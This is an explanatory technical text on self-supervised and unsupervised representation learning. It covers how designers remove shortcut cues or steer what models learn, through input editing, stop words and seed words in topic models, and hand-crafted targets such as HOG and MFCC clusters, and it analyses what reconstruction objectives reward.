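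Projection and colour dropping are two methods for removing misleading colour cues from the input. Projection removes the green-magenta component of every pixel. If *p* holds a pixel's red, green and blue values and *a* = (−1, 2, −1), projection replaces *p* with *p* − (*a*·*p*/6)*a*, where 6 is the squared length of *a*. A greenish pixel (100, 160, 100) has *a*·*p* = 120, so it becomes (120, 120, 120), a neutral grey. A reddish pixel (160, 100, 100) becomes (150, 120, 90) and keeps most of its colour. Colour dropping replaces two of the three colour channels in each patch with faint noise, so the network has no channels to compare.

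Projection raised the coordinate network's error on its best images from 0.255 to 0.321. That is closer to the error expected from guessing, but some of the cue may have remained.

Both remedies produced useful representations. On a standard object-detection benchmark, a network trained from scratch scored 39.8 out of 100. Pretraining on the patch task raised the score to 45.7 with projection and 46.3 with colour dropping. A comparable network pretrained on labelled images scored 54.2. The scores don't show how much each precaution contributed, because Doersch and colleagues reported no detection score with the fringes left in and did not test the gap and the random shifts separately.

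### Training a network to remove shortcuts

Later pretext tasks had shortcuts of their own, including traces of image compression and resizing. In a task where the network must predict how far somebody has rotated a photograph, it can simply look at the orientation of a watermark. Researchers had to discover each of these cues and design a countermeasure by hand. Minderer, Bachem and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, automated the process with a small image-editing network called a lens:

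1. The lens receives a photograph and outputs an edited version.
2. The encoder attempts the pretext task on the edited version, and training reduces its error as usual.
3. Training adjusts the lens in the opposite direction, so that its edits increase the encoder's error.
4. A penalty on the squared difference between the original and edited pixels keeps the edits small.

In the basic version, the lens minimises −*L*(task) + λ*L*(rec), where *L*(task) is the encoder's loss on the pretext task, *L*(rec) is the squared pixel difference between the original and edited images, and λ sets how heavily edits are penalised. The second term keeps the lens from making the task impossible by blanking out the whole picture, so it has to find the small changes that most increase the encoder's loss.

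The method assumes that the features a network uses first are also the easiest for an adversary to disrupt. It therefore uses simplicity bias to find shortcuts, which works only if the easy features are the unwanted ones.

Minderer and colleagues first planted shortcuts in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and trained a network on the rotation task. One shortcut was a small arrow near a corner, and the other was a shift between the colour channels. The table shows how accurately a linear probe could then identify the object in the photograph. Without a planted shortcut, the probe's accuracy was 81.8%.

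| Planted shortcut | Without the lens | With the lens |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 17.8% | 76.8% |
| Colour shift | 19.3% | 73.5% |

The gains on ordinary photographs were much smaller. On ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes, the lens raised accuracy from 46.6% to 48.6% for the rotation task, from 40.2% to 42.1% for the patch-position task, and from 37.2% to 40.9% for a jigsaw puzzle made of image patches. The baselines already used the hand-designed precautions for each task, so there were fewer misleading cues left for the lens to remove.

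The researchers also removed some of those precautions. In every task that normally converts some images to greyscale, the lens fully made up for the loss of that step. In the patch-position task, it could partly replace the random shifts but not a step that standardises the colours of each patch.

### When the lens removes the wrong thing

The pixel penalty probably explains the failure with colour standardisation. Suppose an image has 224 by 224 pixels, each with one brightness value between 0 and 1. Changing a logo of 20 by 20 pixels by 0.5 per pixel adds 400 × 0.5² = 100 to the penalty, while shifting the whole image by a barely visible 0.05 adds about 125. Removing a faint tint can therefore add more to the penalty than removing an obvious logo. The lens did remove the planted colour shift, but cues that fill the image are harder for it. *Localized Shortcut Removal* (2022) is a little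 too narrow in describing the lens as a way to eliminate local shortcuts such as logos.

An easy feature can also be part of the intended structure. ImageNet contains many dogs, and the lens for the rotation task obscured their eyes and noses even at the highest editing penalty shown, but changed their legs only at lower penalties. Minderer and colleagues define a shortcut purely by how easily it solves the pretext task, so a dog's eyes count as one even though they are useful for recognising dogs.

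To avoid losing such features, the researchers encoded every image with and without the lens and joined the two sets of latent variables. This keeps useful cues but also restores harmful ones, so a later classifier can still use the watermark if it happens to predict the labels, much as the probes in Shi and colleagues' experiment used the digit rather than the vehicle. Most of the benefit did not depend on joining the two sets, since the lens improved ImageNet accuracy by 1.1 to 3.6 percentage points with the edited images alone.

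The lens lowered the ImageNet accuracy of SimCLR, a contrastive method whose augmentations already change colours and blur images. Accuracy fell below the original 68.9% at every editing strength the researchers tried. The edits resembled SimCLR's own augmentations, which suggests its designers had already found the main shortcuts by hand. However, the average score on 19 other tasks rose from 48.8 to 51.5. Scores fell slightly on natural photographs, from 51.1 to 50.0, but rose from 33.8 to 40.2 on tasks that depend on the structure of a scene.

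### Topic models and stop words

Topic models have a similar problem with text. Given a collection of documents, a topic model infers a set of topics, each a probability distribution over words, and the proportion of each topic in each document. In a model of newspaper articles, one topic might give high probability to "film", "theater" and "director", and another to "store", "market" and "consumer". No one specifies these themes in advance, and people usually interpret a topic by reading its most probable words.

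The best-known version, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), assumes that each word in a document comes from picking a topic at random according to the document's topic proportions, then drawing a word from that topic's distribution. Training finds topics and proportions that make the observed words probable.

This objective counts every word, including "the" and "of". Suppose "the" makes up 6% of the words in every document. The model can match this for any mixture of topics by giving "the" a probability of 6% in every topic. If "museum" has a probability of 1% in the topic on art, "the" will rank above it. The model fits the text correctly, but the top of the topic's ranked word list is useless to a reader.

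The usual remedy is to delete common words with little content (stop words) before training. In *Pulling Out the Stops* (Schofield, Magnusson and Mimno, 2017), a standard list of about 500 stop words accounted for 40–50% of the text. When Fan, Doshi-Velez and Miratrix trained LDA on posts from online autism forums without deleting any words, 76% of the top words in its topics were stop words (*Assessing Topic Model Relevance*, 2017).

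Standard lists cannot cover words that are uninformative only in a particular collection. On the autism forums, "child", "son" and "parent" appear in discussions of almost everything. When Fan and colleagues asked people to mark uninformative words, they marked 71% of the top words when nothing had been deleted, and still marked 26% after the words on a standard list had been removed.

Fan and colleagues changed the model's prior, which acts like a set of imaginary starting word counts, instead of deleting more words. They set aside one topic for frequent words. In the other topics, the prior favoured words that are common in some documents but rare across the collection. People then marked only 17% of the top words as uninformative.

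Stop lists may also improve topics less than they seem to. Schofield and colleagues compared deleting stop words before training with deleting them from the finished topics. On newspaper articles, a classifier that used only the topics' top words identified a document's main topic 69.4% of the time with deletion before training, 69.9% with deletion afterwards and 47.1% with no deletion. The timing also made no significant difference to how well the model predicted new documents. Most of the gain therefore came from tidying the topics' word lists, though they noticed that a topic about reviews lost some of its typical words when they deleted stop words after training. They recommend deleting only the most frequent and obvious stop words, because a long custom list takes work and may bias the model towards what the analyst already considers important.

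### Steering topics with seed words

Stop lists discourage unwanted patterns. A designer can also encourage wanted ones, without changing the text, by listing a few words for a theme. The model then gives these seed words, also called anchor words, more weight in one of its topics.

*Seeded Poisson Factorization* (Prostmaier, Vávra and colleagues, 2025) steers topics toward chosen themes by raising the expected weight of each theme's seed words in its topic. Before training, an ordinary word has an expected weight of 0.3/0.3 = 1. A seed word has an added component with an expected weight of 1.0/0.3, or about 3.3, for a total of about 4.3. Training can shrink the added component if the text doesn't support it, so a badly chosen seed need not ruin the topic. On Amazon reviews, with product categories as the themes, the method classified reviews better than two earlier seeded models, keyATM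 and SeededLDA, and was faster.

Newer topic models often represent words and topics as points in a shared space. *Retrieving Patristic References and Modelling Topics in Bullinger's Reformation Correspondence* (2026) starts each seeded topic at the average position of its seed words and penalises movement away from that position. The researchers used this to turn 11 broad categories of letters into 16 seeded topics, separating, for example, church discipline from the controversy over the Eucharist.

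Seeds influence topics but do not define them. *EpiLens* (2026), which used a seeded version of the topic model BERTopic as a baseline for sorting epidemiology papers, notes that the resulting topics can merge, split or ignore the intended categories, so an analyst still has to interpret them. Frequent words also remain a problem with seeding. In Fan and colleagues' test on the autism forums, seeding every topic with medical terms still left 54% stop words. Adding the set-aside topic and the frequency-based prior reduced this to 9%.

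Stronger seeding can make a model return little more than the designer's list of seed words. Ebrahimi and Peltonen (2025), in *Constrained Non-negative Matrix Factorization for Guided Topic Modeling of Minority Topics*, compared several seeded models on 500 short Finnish texts, after adding mental health words to roughly a tenth of them. GuidedLDA, SeededLDA and CorEx mostly inserted the seed words into their topics and found little else.

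Ebrahimi and Peltonen's method uses one list of seed words for the whole subject, and the model learns how to divide the subject into topics. Each guided topic must give at least a minimum share of its weight to seed words, and documents without any seed words can contain only a limited amount of a guided topic. The method matched the planted topics best, but the test was small. About 50 altered texts covered 18 planted topics, or fewer than three texts per topic, and the models had only seven topics set aside for those 18. Ebrahimi and Peltonen also ran the method on millions of real YouTube comments, but had no true topics to score it against.

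### Better predictions, less meaningful topics

A designer might choose between topic models by held-out likelihood, the probability that a model gives to documents it has not seen. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) tested whether this measure agrees with human judgement. Participants saw the five most probable words of a topic together with an intruder, a word improbable in that topic but probable in another. In a coherent topic, such as "dog, cat, horse, pig, cow", an intruder like "apple" is easy to spot. One real topic contained "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", and seven of the eight people who saw it picked "taxis" as the intruder, although the model had put that word in the topic.

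In a second test, people saw the start of a document and four topics, and picked the topic that did not belong. The study compared three kinds of model, each with 50, 100 or 150 topics, trained on newspaper and Wikipedia articles. The correlated topic model, which allows some topics to appear together more often than others, usually predicted new documents best. On Wikipedia with 150 topics, its average log-likelihood per word was −7.39, against −7.43 for LDA. But people agreed with it least on both tests. Across all the models, higher likelihood tended to go with lower agreement on the word test.

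Chang and colleagues had already deleted stop words and proper nouns, so those words do not explain the result. The test itself may account for part of the gap, because the correlated model finds many related topics, and an intruder from a closely related topic is harder to spot. Still, likelihood measures only how well a model predicts words, and a topic can improve those predictions without meaning anything to a reader.

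Automated coherence scores, which are higher for topics whose top words often occur together, have a similar weakness. On the autism forums, "and" and "the" appear together in 58% of posts, but "autism" and "child" in only 3%. Using one such score, where closer to zero is better, Fan and colleagues found that topics full of stop words scored −554, while the much more readable topics from their frequency-based prior scored −1,612.

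Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, repeated the intruder test with six older and newer topic models on articles in the philosophy of science. Philosophy students made nearly 4,000 judgements across this test and a second one, which checked whether topics were distinct from one another. Coherence scores did not always match the students' ability to find the intruder. None of the six models used seed words, but the result is a reason for caution about seeded models supported only by automated scores.

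### Useful cues removed and harmful cues missed

Editing the input can fail by removing a cue that carried useful information. Colour dropping hides the colour fringes that lenses produce, but also the colours that distinguish many birds and fruits. *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (2017) proposes a gentler alternative called chroma blurring, which separates colour from light intensity and blurs only the colour. This removes fine fringes, partly preserves larger patches of colour, and keeps the outlines of objects sharp. In text, stop words are a nuisance for someone studying subject matter, but could be the intended structure for someone studying writing style.

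The designer may also miss a cue. Doersch and colleagues thought carefully about shortcuts but overlooked the colour fringes until they inspected what the network treated as similar.

The lens can help with this second problem, since comparing images before and after editing shows what the encoder was using. When Minderer and colleagues trained on frames from YouTube videos, the lens mostly edited overlaid text and sharp horizontal and vertical edges, which they think may come from the black bars around many videos. But a person still has to decide which cues are unwanted, and a cue that requires large edits to remove may never show up in the comparison.

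## Hand-crafted features as prediction targets

A designer can also leave the input untouched and change what the model has to predict. In masked prediction, the designer hides part of each input and trains the model to predict a target from the rest. The obvious target is the hidden part itself, such as its pixels, but the designer can instead use a hand-crafted feature of that part, computed by a rule that discards a nuisance variable. If the rule ignores brightness, predicting how bright the hidden part was doesn't lower the model's loss, so training does less to make the model encode brightness.

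This is a milder step than editing the input. The encoder still receives the brightness of the visible part and may use it wherever it helps, but a cue that turns out to be useful also remains available for later training.

### Histograms of oriented gradients

The best-known target of this kind is the histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), which Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs introduced in 2005 for detecting pedestrians. It records which way the edges run in each small area of an image:

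1. At each pixel, subtract the brightness of the left neighbour from that of the right one, and the upper from the lower. The two differences form the gradient, which has a size and a direction.
2. Divide the image into cells, typically of 8 by 8 pixels, and divide the directions from 0° to 180° into nine bins of 20° each.
3. Within each cell, let every pixel add the size of its gradient to the bin for its direction. The result is a histogram of nine numbers.
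4. Divide the histogram by its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This step is called contrast normalisation.

Suppose a pixel's neighbours have brightness 100 on the left, 140 on the right, 90 above and 120 below. The differences are 40 and 30, so the gradient has size 50 and a direction of about 37°, and the pixel adds 50 to the second bin. Adding the same brightness to every pixel leaves the gradients unchanged. If the whole photograph becomes 20 units brighter, for example, the neighbours have values of 120, 160, 110 and 140, and the differences are still 40 and 30.

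Higher contrast multiplies every difference, so it changes the gradients, but the normalisation in step 4 cancels the effect. If a cell has only two non-empty bins, with values (3, 4), its histogram has length 5 and normalises to (0.6, 0.8). Doubling the contrast gives (6, 8), which has length 10 and also normalises to (0.6, 0.8).

HOG also changes little when an edge moves slightly within its cell. It still responds to some effects of lighting. The border of a shadow is an edge, and moving a lamp from the left of an object to above it can change the directions of the gradients. In nearly blank cells, normalisation turns even a faint (0.03, 0.04) into (0.6, 0.8), so noise can count as much as a strong edge.

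### MaskFeat

*Masked Feature Prediction for Self-Supervised Visual Pre-Training* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2021) introduces MaskFeat, which trains a modern network to predict HOG. MaskFeat divides an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and replaces 40% of them with a learned placeholder. The network receives the remaining patches in full colour and predicts the HOG of the missing ones. Each patch has four cells, with nine bins per cell for each of three colour channels, so the target has 108 numbers, compared with 768 pixel values. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted and true histograms. For video, the method hides blocks that span space and time.

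The researchers compared HOG with other targets, then fine-tuned each network by continuing to train all its weights on labelled data. The table gives accuracy on Kinetics-400, a set of short videos of human actions, and on ImageNet.

| Target in pretraining | Kinetics-400 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None (trained from scratch) | 81.1% | 81.8% |
| Pixel colours | 80.7% | 82.5% |
| Codes from a trained autoencoder | 81.7% | 82.8% |
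| HOG | 82.2% | 83.6% |
| Features from DINO | 82.5% | 84.0% |
| Features from networks trained with labels | 81.9% | 81.9–82.6% |
| Class labels guessed by another network | – | 78.8% |

DINO is a self-supervised method that trains a network to give matching outputs for different crops of the same photograph. Using its features as targets resembles a joint-embedding predictive objective, except that the network supplying the targets stays fixed.

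Pixel targets made the video model slightly worse than no pretraining. One of the researchers' examples suggests why. Given part of a balloon, the pixel model filled in a red one. This was a sensible guess, but the real balloon was black, so the loss was large. HOG penalises such a guess much less because red and black balloons have similar outlines. Squared error on pixels also favours whatever varies most, as in the example of brightness and shape. Training on pixels and HOG together, with equal weight, gave 82.3% accuracy on ImageNet, lower than either target alone.

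Edge histograms outperformed pixels only with contrast normalisation. Without it, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 83.6% to 82.2%, slightly below the result for pixels. But invariance to contrast may not fully explain the gain. Dividing each histogram by the sum of its entries, instead of its length, cancels contrast just as well, but accuracy reached only 82.8%. For example, this division turns both (3, 4) and (6, 8) into (0.43, 0.57).

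A good target also does not prevent the model from using shortcuts in the visible part of the input. When Wei and colleagues hid whole stretches of consecutive video frames, the model could fill them in by interpolating between the frames on either side. Even with HOG as the target, the model reached 81.0% accuracy on Kinetics-400, no better than training from scratch.

These figures don't show whether HOG made the network rely less on lighting. Fine-tuning uses labels to adjust every weight, and an ordinary test set cannot expose shortcuts, so a network could encode lighting in detail and still score 83.6%. Wei and colleagues could have tested this directly by probing the frozen latent variables for brightness or by relighting the test images, but they did neither. They did train linear probes on MaskFeat's latent variables to recognise objects, and these did far worse than probes on a contrastive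 model. MaskFeat's latent variables are therefore a good starting point for further training, but object classes are not easy to extract from them.

### Speech sounds from crude clusters

Speech researchers have long summarised sound with mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a hand-designed description of how a short slice of sound spreads its energy over frequencies, on a scale modelled on human hearing. Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021), in *HuBERT*, used them as the first targets for a speech model:

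1. Compute 39 numbers for each short slice, or frame: 13 coefficients, their rates of change, and the rates of change of those.
2. Group the frames into 100 clusters of similar sound with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. The cluster number of a frame becomes its target.
3. Hide stretches of the recording, each ten steps or 0.2 seconds long, and train the network to predict the cluster numbers there.
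4. Take the latent variables from a middle layer of the trained network, group them into 500 new clusters, and train again with those as targets.

The first clusters are crude, since knowing a frame's cluster removes only about 24% of the uncertainty about which speech sound it belongs to. The table shows how the word error rate (lower is better) after fine-tuning on transcribed speech depends on which frames count in the pretraining loss.

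| Source of targets | Uncertainty removed | Hidden frames only | Hidden and visible, equal weight | Visible frames only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFCCs, 100 clusters | 24% | 17.86 | 29.57 | 96.37 |
| First model, 500 clusters | 64% | 11.91 | 13.47 | 23.29 |
| Second model, 500 clusters | 70% | 10.75 | 11.59 | 13.79 |
| Recogniser trained with labels | 81% | 10.38 | 9.16 | 9.79 |

A model trained to predict MFCC clusters only for visible frames got almost every word wrong. The network can work out a visible frame's cluster from the frame itself, so it learns to imitate the clustering, including its errors. To predict a hidden frame's cluster, it has to use the surrounding speech, which requires some knowledge of which sounds follow which. Hsu and colleagues conclude that it matters more for the targets to be consistent than correct. Predicting only hidden frames matters most when the targets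 are poor. With targets from a recogniser trained on labelled speech, including the visible frames improved the result.

However, predicting from context does not filter out every nuisance. A speaker's voice and the hum of a microphone last for the whole recording, so the model can infer them from the visible frames. If the clusters differ between voices, encoding the voice helps the model predict the clusters. Word error rates would not show this, because a model can transcribe well and still encode who is speaking.

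Refining the hand-crafted target helped little. Using 500 MFCC clusters instead of 100 slightly raised the error rate, to 18.40, and the best combination of several clusterings lowered it only to 16.73. MFCCs were necessary to start training, but replacing them with the model's own features lowered the error rate to 11.91.

### Radar noise and vegetation

Satellite images have nuisances that specialists know well. Wang, Hernández Hernández and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Guided Masked Autoencoder for Self-supervised Learning in Remote Sensing*, tested several traditional descriptors as targets, including HOG and normalised difference indices. The vegetation index, for example, is

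(near-infrared − red) / (near-infrared + red).

Leaves reflect much more near-infrared light than red. If the near-infrared value is 0.5 and the red value is 0.1, the index is (0.5 − 0.1)/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 0.67. Halving the illumination reduces the values to 0.25 and 0.05 but leaves the index unchanged. Dividing by the sum cancels overall brightness, much as normalisation cancels contrast in HOG.

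On images with 13 bands of visible and infrared light, the choice of target made little difference. After fine-tuning on a tenth of a land-cover dataset, pixel targets scored 84.8, HOG 85.0, the indices 84.6, and HOG combined with the indices 85.2. Wang and colleagues say the indices did worst on their own because each pixel's index is computed from that pixel alone, so the target contains little information about shape.

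HOG helped much more on radar images, where it raised the score from 74.9 to 78.0. Radar images contain speckle, a grainy pattern that multiplies the true signal by random amounts. A model with pixel targets has to predict this pattern, even though the visible patches hold little information about it. HOG pools gradients over a cell, which averages out some of the speckle. Predicting a plain edge map gave no improvement over pixels (74.9), so emphasising edges alone was not enough.

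The advantage on radar did not extend to every task. When the models labeled each pixel by land cover type, HOG improved the radar score only from 38.9 to 39.3, while HOG with the indices improved the score on the 13-band images from 48.0 to 51.4. Wang and colleagues suggest that fine detail in radar images is hard to interpret.

### Handwriting without the paper

Writer retrieval means searching an archive for documents in the same handwriting as a given one. A network can match fragments by their paper or parchment instead of their handwriting, because fragments torn from one page share both a writer and a background. *SAGHOG* (Peer, Kleber and Sablatnig, 2024) trained a network on small colour patches of historical manuscripts, with three quarters of each patch hidden. The target was the HOG of the page after conversion to pure black and white, so the network never had to predict the paper's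 colour or texture.

They tested the method on HisFrag20, a collection of artificially torn fragments, and Historical-WI, whose pages are already black and white. The scores are mean average precision, which is higher when documents by the right writer appear nearer the top of the search results.

| Target | HisFrag20 | Historical-WI |
|---|---|---|
| None (trained from scratch) | 47.4 | 71.1 |
| Pixels | 50.6 | 71.9 |
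| HOG of the colour image | 53.1 | 73.3 |
| HOG of the greyscale image | 54.1 | 73.3 |
| HOG of the black-and-white image | 54.6 | 73.3 |

Replacing pixels with HOG produced most of the improvement, and removing the colour and background from the target added another 1.5 points on the fragments. On Historical-WI, where no background remained, a conventional convolutional network without pretraining also scored 73.3.

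Before pretraining, Peer and colleagues used a segmentation model to extract the handwriting from each scan, removing book covers and colour charts. This step raised the score on the fragments from 50.5 to 54.6, a difference about as large as the one between using pixels and using black-and-white HOG as the prediction target.

Results from an earlier method trained on whole fragments also give some indirect evidence about the shortcut. That method found a correct document as its first result more often (85.2% against 81.7%), but had a much lower mean average precision (46.6 against 57.2 for the best version of SAGHOG). Peer and colleagues think that such methods match backgrounds, which easily finds another piece of the same page but not the writer's other pages. The two methods differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot confirm this explanation.

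### Hand shapes and heart rates

*DINO Eats Geometry* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses targets that contain more expert knowledge. In sign language, hand shape carries meaning, while the signer's appearance and the camera angle are nuisances. Hu, He and colleagues trained a video model to predict the rotations of 15 finger joints and the positions of 21 points on the hand, including in hidden frames. By definition, the finger rotations do not depend on the camera's position. People designed these coordinates, but a separate neural network, which the model does not need after training, estimates their values from the video, so the targets are only partly hand-crafted. A second objective trains the model to treat frames from different videos as similar when their hand geometry is similar.

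Unlike the HOG studies, this one directly tested whether the intended structure became easier to find despite differences in signer and sign. For each clip, the researchers retrieved the five nearest clips of other signers making other signs, and measured the share that had the same handshape according to human labels. That share was 0.49 for a model trained without geometry. Predicting the geometry raised it to 0.55, and adding the second objective raised it to 0.61. With the same two changes, scores for translating American Sign Language into English, measured by overlap with a reference translation, rose from 15.6 to 16.5 and then to 17.9.

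The estimated targets introduce errors, particularly for blurred or touching hands. Hu and colleagues therefore gave less weight to frames where the estimated pose jumped abruptly, though this may also down-weight rapid signing.

*PRISM-CTG* (Wong, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) applied clinical knowledge to cardiotocography, the monitoring of a baby's heart rate and the mother's contractions before birth. The team computed 17 features for each stretch of a recording, including the baseline heart rate and its short-term variability, and converted each set of 17 into a single code for the model to predict. The model also reconstructed hidden parts of the signal and predicted facts about the pregnancy, such as gestational age. It had the best average result across seven diagnostic and prediction tasks, with an area under the curve of 0.808 (0.5 is guessing). The next best self-supervised method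 scored 0.773.

It is unclear how much the 17 features contributed. Removing them together with the facts about the pregnancy lowered average performance by 3.95%, but Wong and colleagues did not report removing the features alone. The model also predicts the features only for visible stretches of the signal, from which it can calculate them. Crude targets worked worst in that setting in the speech experiments, although this model also had other objectives to learn from.

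### When edges follow the light

Cuneiform signs consist of wedges pressed into clay, and much of any photograph of one shows bare surface, so edges would seem an ideal target. Niaz, Alper and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Specific Self-Supervised Learning for Cuneiform Sign Representation*, tested this idea with about 940,000 unlabelled images of signs. After ten passes over the data, a linear probe on a model trained to reconstruct ordinary pixels identified 34.7% of signs correctly. Every version that emphasised edges did worse:

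- Predicting an edge map in addition to the pixels gave 29.7%.
- Giving more weight to errors in patches with many edges gave 31.3%.
- Hiding patches with many edges first gave 31.9%, with the same total share of the image hidden.

Niaz and colleagues suspect that the lighting is to blame. A wedge is a dent that shows in a photograph mainly through its shading, so the edges depend on the lamp's position as well as on what the scribe wrote. Cracks, ruled lines and the rim of the tablet also produce strong edges. HOG might well be sensitive to lighting too, since contrast normalisation cannot correct for a change in the lamp's position. Niaz and colleagues suggest trying 3D scans or photographs taken under several lights.

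The experiment did not test HOG, and it added edges to the pixel target instead of replacing the pixels, a combination that also gave disappointing results in MaskFeat. Training was also short. The standard model reached 43.7% after 100 passes, but the researchers did not train the edge versions for that long. The result shows that a plausible descriptor can fail, but it is weak evidence about how a pure edge target would do with full training.

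### When a fixed descriptor beats a learned target

Learned targets generally give higher accuracy than hand-crafted ones, but the margin can be small and the extra computation large. When Wei and colleagues trained MaskFeat for 1,600 passes over ImageNet instead of 300, it reached 84.0% accuracy with HOG targets and 84.2% with DINO features, its best targets. Training the DINO network that supplied those features had already taken the equivalent of 1,535 passes. HOG needs no other network and takes almost no time to compute.

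A target can fail by omitting the intended structure as well as by including a nuisance. Some learned targets also gave lower accuracy than HOG, including features from networks trained with labels. Predicting guessed class labels left the model less accurate than one trained from scratch. Wei and colleagues suggest that a class label discards too much. Every patch of a dog has the label "dog", whether it shows an ear or a paw, so predicting the label does not require the model to learn how the parts fit together.

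A fixed descriptor is most useful when the designer can identify the nuisance and write a rule that cancels it, as with radar speckle or the colour of parchment. The designer can then check by arithmetic what the target ignores, as in the example of (3, 4) and (6, 8). Targets learned by a network can't be checked this way. If they encode the make of the camera, a model trained to predict them is rewarded for encoding it too.

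## What reconstruction objectives reward

Ordinary pixel reconstruction uses squared error, which favours whatever varies most, even when the designer cares about something else. Using histograms of oriented gradients (HOG) as the target changes which errors count in the loss.

### Squared error and principal components

The simplest case is a linear autoencoder, whose encoder and decoder each multiply their input by a matrix. Suppose the data have mean zero and the encoder outputs *k* numbers. The decoder's outputs then lie in a *k*-dimensional subspace, and the best reconstruction of any input is its projection onto that subspace. With these projections, the average squared error equals the variance outside the subspace. Minimising the error therefore means choosing the subspace that captures the most variance, which is spanned by the first *k* directions of principal component analysis.

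If the principal directions are ordered from largest variance to smallest, the remaining error is the sum of the variances after the *k*th. In the earlier example, the variances are 9 for brightness and 1 for shape, so keeping only brightness leaves an error of 1.

Minimizing a linear autoencoder's reconstruction error determines the subspace but not the individual latent variables, since the decoder can undo any invertible mixture of them. Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019) proved in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* that adding a common penalty on squared weights makes the principal directions recoverable from the decoder.

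### Steering by reweighting errors

In the earlier example, multiplying the shape measurement by 4 made the learner keep shape. The designer can get the same result without changing the data by multiplying every squared error in shape by 16, the square of 4. The total loss is then the squared error in brightness plus *w* times the squared error in shape, where the weight *w* is 16.

| Weight *w* on shape errors | Loss if the learner keeps brightness | Loss if it keeps shape | Choice |
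|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | Brightness |
| 4 | 4 | 9 | Brightness |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | Tie |
| 16 | 16 | 9 | Shape |

Reweighting the loss is therefore a way to steer the learner, but a small adjustment may not change what it keeps. For example, doubling the shape measurement is equivalent to giving shape a weight of 4 in the loss, and the learner still keeps brightness.

The method is harder to apply to photographs because no pixel measures shape, so a designer has to weight a proxy for shape, which may be a poor one. When Niaz and colleagues gave more weight to errors in patches with many edges, their model became worse at recognising cuneiform signs. Rescaling every principal direction to the same variance would remove the preference for brightness, but it would also make sensor noise count as much as the outline of an object.

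### Recognising objects from low-variance directions

In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) tested whether the directions that matter most for reconstruction are also useful for recognising objects. They computed the principal directions of TinyImagenet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, removed some of these directions from every training and test image, and trained a supervised classifier on the filtered images.

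The classifier reached 45% accuracy using only the top directions, which held 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% using only the bottom directions, which held 20%. Discarding the top 80% of the variance therefore reduced accuracy less than discarding the last 10%. In natural photographs, the top directions mostly describe broad areas of light and colour, while the edges and textures that distinguish objects contribute little variance.

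The bottom set contains far more directions than the top one, because variance falls off exponentially across the principal directions of natural images. The bottom set's advantage may therefore come partly from giving the classifier more inputs.

Balestriero and LeCun also derived a score for how well reconstruction and classification agree. It measures how much of the label information a linear predictor could recover from the top *k* directions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score depended heavily on the images:

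- For images without a background, it was high even when *k* was only 20% of the number of input dimensions.
- It was lower for CIFAR-100 than for CIFAR-10, which has similar photographs but 10 classes instead of 100.
- For TinyImagenet, it rose only in proportion to *k*, so full agreement required keeping every direction.

The theory behind the score is linear, but Balestriero and LeCun prove that it also describes a network with a powerful nonlinear encoder, either at the start of training or, if the decoder is linear, throughout. For other networks they rely on experiments, in which several kinds of deep autoencoder learned the top directions first and the bottom ones exponentially more slowly. This may be why accuracy on recognition tasks keeps improving long after the reconstructions look good. The accuracy of masked autoencoders, which reconstruct hidden patches of an image, was still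 rising after 1,600 passes over ImageNet.

Autoencoders that reconstruct images equally well can differ widely in how useful their features are for classification. Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of autoencoders on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. One model in each pair was trained only to reconstruct images, while the other was also trained with labels through a classifier attached to its latent variables. Models with the same reconstruction error, on both training and test images, ranged from 50% to almost 90% in classification accuracy. If the details that identify an object make up 1% of the pixel variance, discarding them all barely raises the reconstruction error. But the more accurate models were trained with labels, so the experiment doesn't show that training on reconstruction alone would produce such features.

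### Why Gaussian noise does not help

A denoising autoencoder reconstructs an input from a damaged copy, and the type of damage can affect which features it keeps. But Balestriero and LeCun proved that adding Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction does not change which features a linear model keeps.

Suppose a direction has variance λ and the noise has variance σ². The best linear estimate of the original value multiplies the noisy value by λ/(λ + σ²). Keeping this direction then reduces the error by

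λ²/(λ + σ²).

With σ² = 4, keeping brightness reduces the error by 81/13, or about 6.2, and keeping shape reduces it by 1/5, or 0.2. The reduction increases with λ at any noise level, so the order of the directions stays the same and the learner still keeps brightness.

The result depends on the noise being equal in all directions. If the designer adds noise only to brightness, keeping brightness reduces the error by 81/(9 + σ²), while keeping shape still reduces it by 1. The learner therefore keeps shape once the noise variance σ² exceeds 72. But this requires the designer to know that brightness is the nuisance and to add very strong noise.

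### Why masking can help

Masking hides some pixels completely, which favours patterns that help predict the hidden pixels from the visible ones. Suppose one pixel contains random speckle with variance 3. Two other pixels lie on the same edge, so they always have equal values, each with variance 1. Without masking, storing the speckle removes 3 units of error and storing the edge removes 2, so an encoder that can store only one number keeps the speckle.

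If each pixel is now hidden at random three quarters of the time, the speckle is visible in a quarter of cases, so storing it reduces the expected error by 0.25 × 3 = 0.75. At least one of the edge pixels is visible about 44% of the time, and either one is enough to fill in both. Storing the edge therefore reduces the expected error by about 0.44 × 2 = 0.88, which makes it the better choice for the encoder. The standard masked autoencoder (MAE) counts errors only on hidden pixels. Storing the speckle then gains nothing, because no other pixel depends on it.

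Masking does not filter out a nuisance that affects the whole input, such as a photograph's overall brightness or tint, or a speaker's voice in a recording.

Balestriero and LeCun note that masking raised the ImageNet accuracy of models trained by reconstruction from about 50% to 74%. In their linear analysis, masking improved the agreement between reconstruction and classification for CIFAR-100. For a set of handwritten Arabic digits, where the two already agreed well, masking reduced the agreement unless the masks covered single pixels. The best patch size also differed between datasets. A designer can rule out Gaussian noise without labels, but can't tell without them whether a particular mask will help.

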